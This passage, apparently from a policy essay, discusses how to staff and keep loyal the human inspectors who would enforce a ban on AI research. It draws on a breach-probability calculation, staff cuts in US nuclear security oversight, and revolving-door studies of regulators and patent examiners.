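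Even a small loss of skill could matter if one breach might be catastrophic. Suppose ten groups attempt covert projects during a ban, and inspectors have a 98 per cent chance of stopping each. The chance that at least one gets through is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10). If staff losses reduce the inspectors' success rate to 95 per cent, that chance rises to about 40 per cent. An AI inspectorate might therefore fail completely with a miss rate that would be good for a drug agency.

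Recent staff losses in American nuclear security show that the concern is realistic. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has cut back its oversight of nuclear material security after losing staff (Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). Inspectors general, who audit agencies, have also lost staff, with the average office in a cabinet department shrinking by 19 per cent after the end of 2024 (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*).

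These losses came from general civil service cuts, so they show what happens when an agency loses staff, but not that an end date would make staff leave. Texas agencies come up for review every 12 years, and most of their employees can reasonably expect to keep their jobs. An AI inspector might worry more if experts were publicly debating whether the ban should end next year. The guaranteed payment would help keep inspectors if they forfeited it by leaving early, because staying would then become more valuable as the end approached.

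The evidence is mixed on whether officials go easy on firms that might later hire them. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private firms had generally been tougher in court, perhaps to show off their skill. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Licensing AI research is more like examining patents, since a lenient decision attracts less attention than a lost case. A sponsor could ban inspectors from working for licensed companies for some years after they leave, but it would probably have to pay them more.

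The sponsor could also leave the inspectors' jobs and loyalties alone and let people outside the inspectorate decide when to end the ban. Committed inspectors may be the best at finding covert projects, and their commitment does less harm if others decide when to stop. The sponsor would also have to keep enforcement at full strength until that decision took effect. Texas law partly provides for this by letting an agency keep its full powers for up to a year after its abolition, though it cannot make the staff stay. The outside decision-makers would still need the inspectors' figures on missing chips and covert projects, so they would need the right to check them independently.
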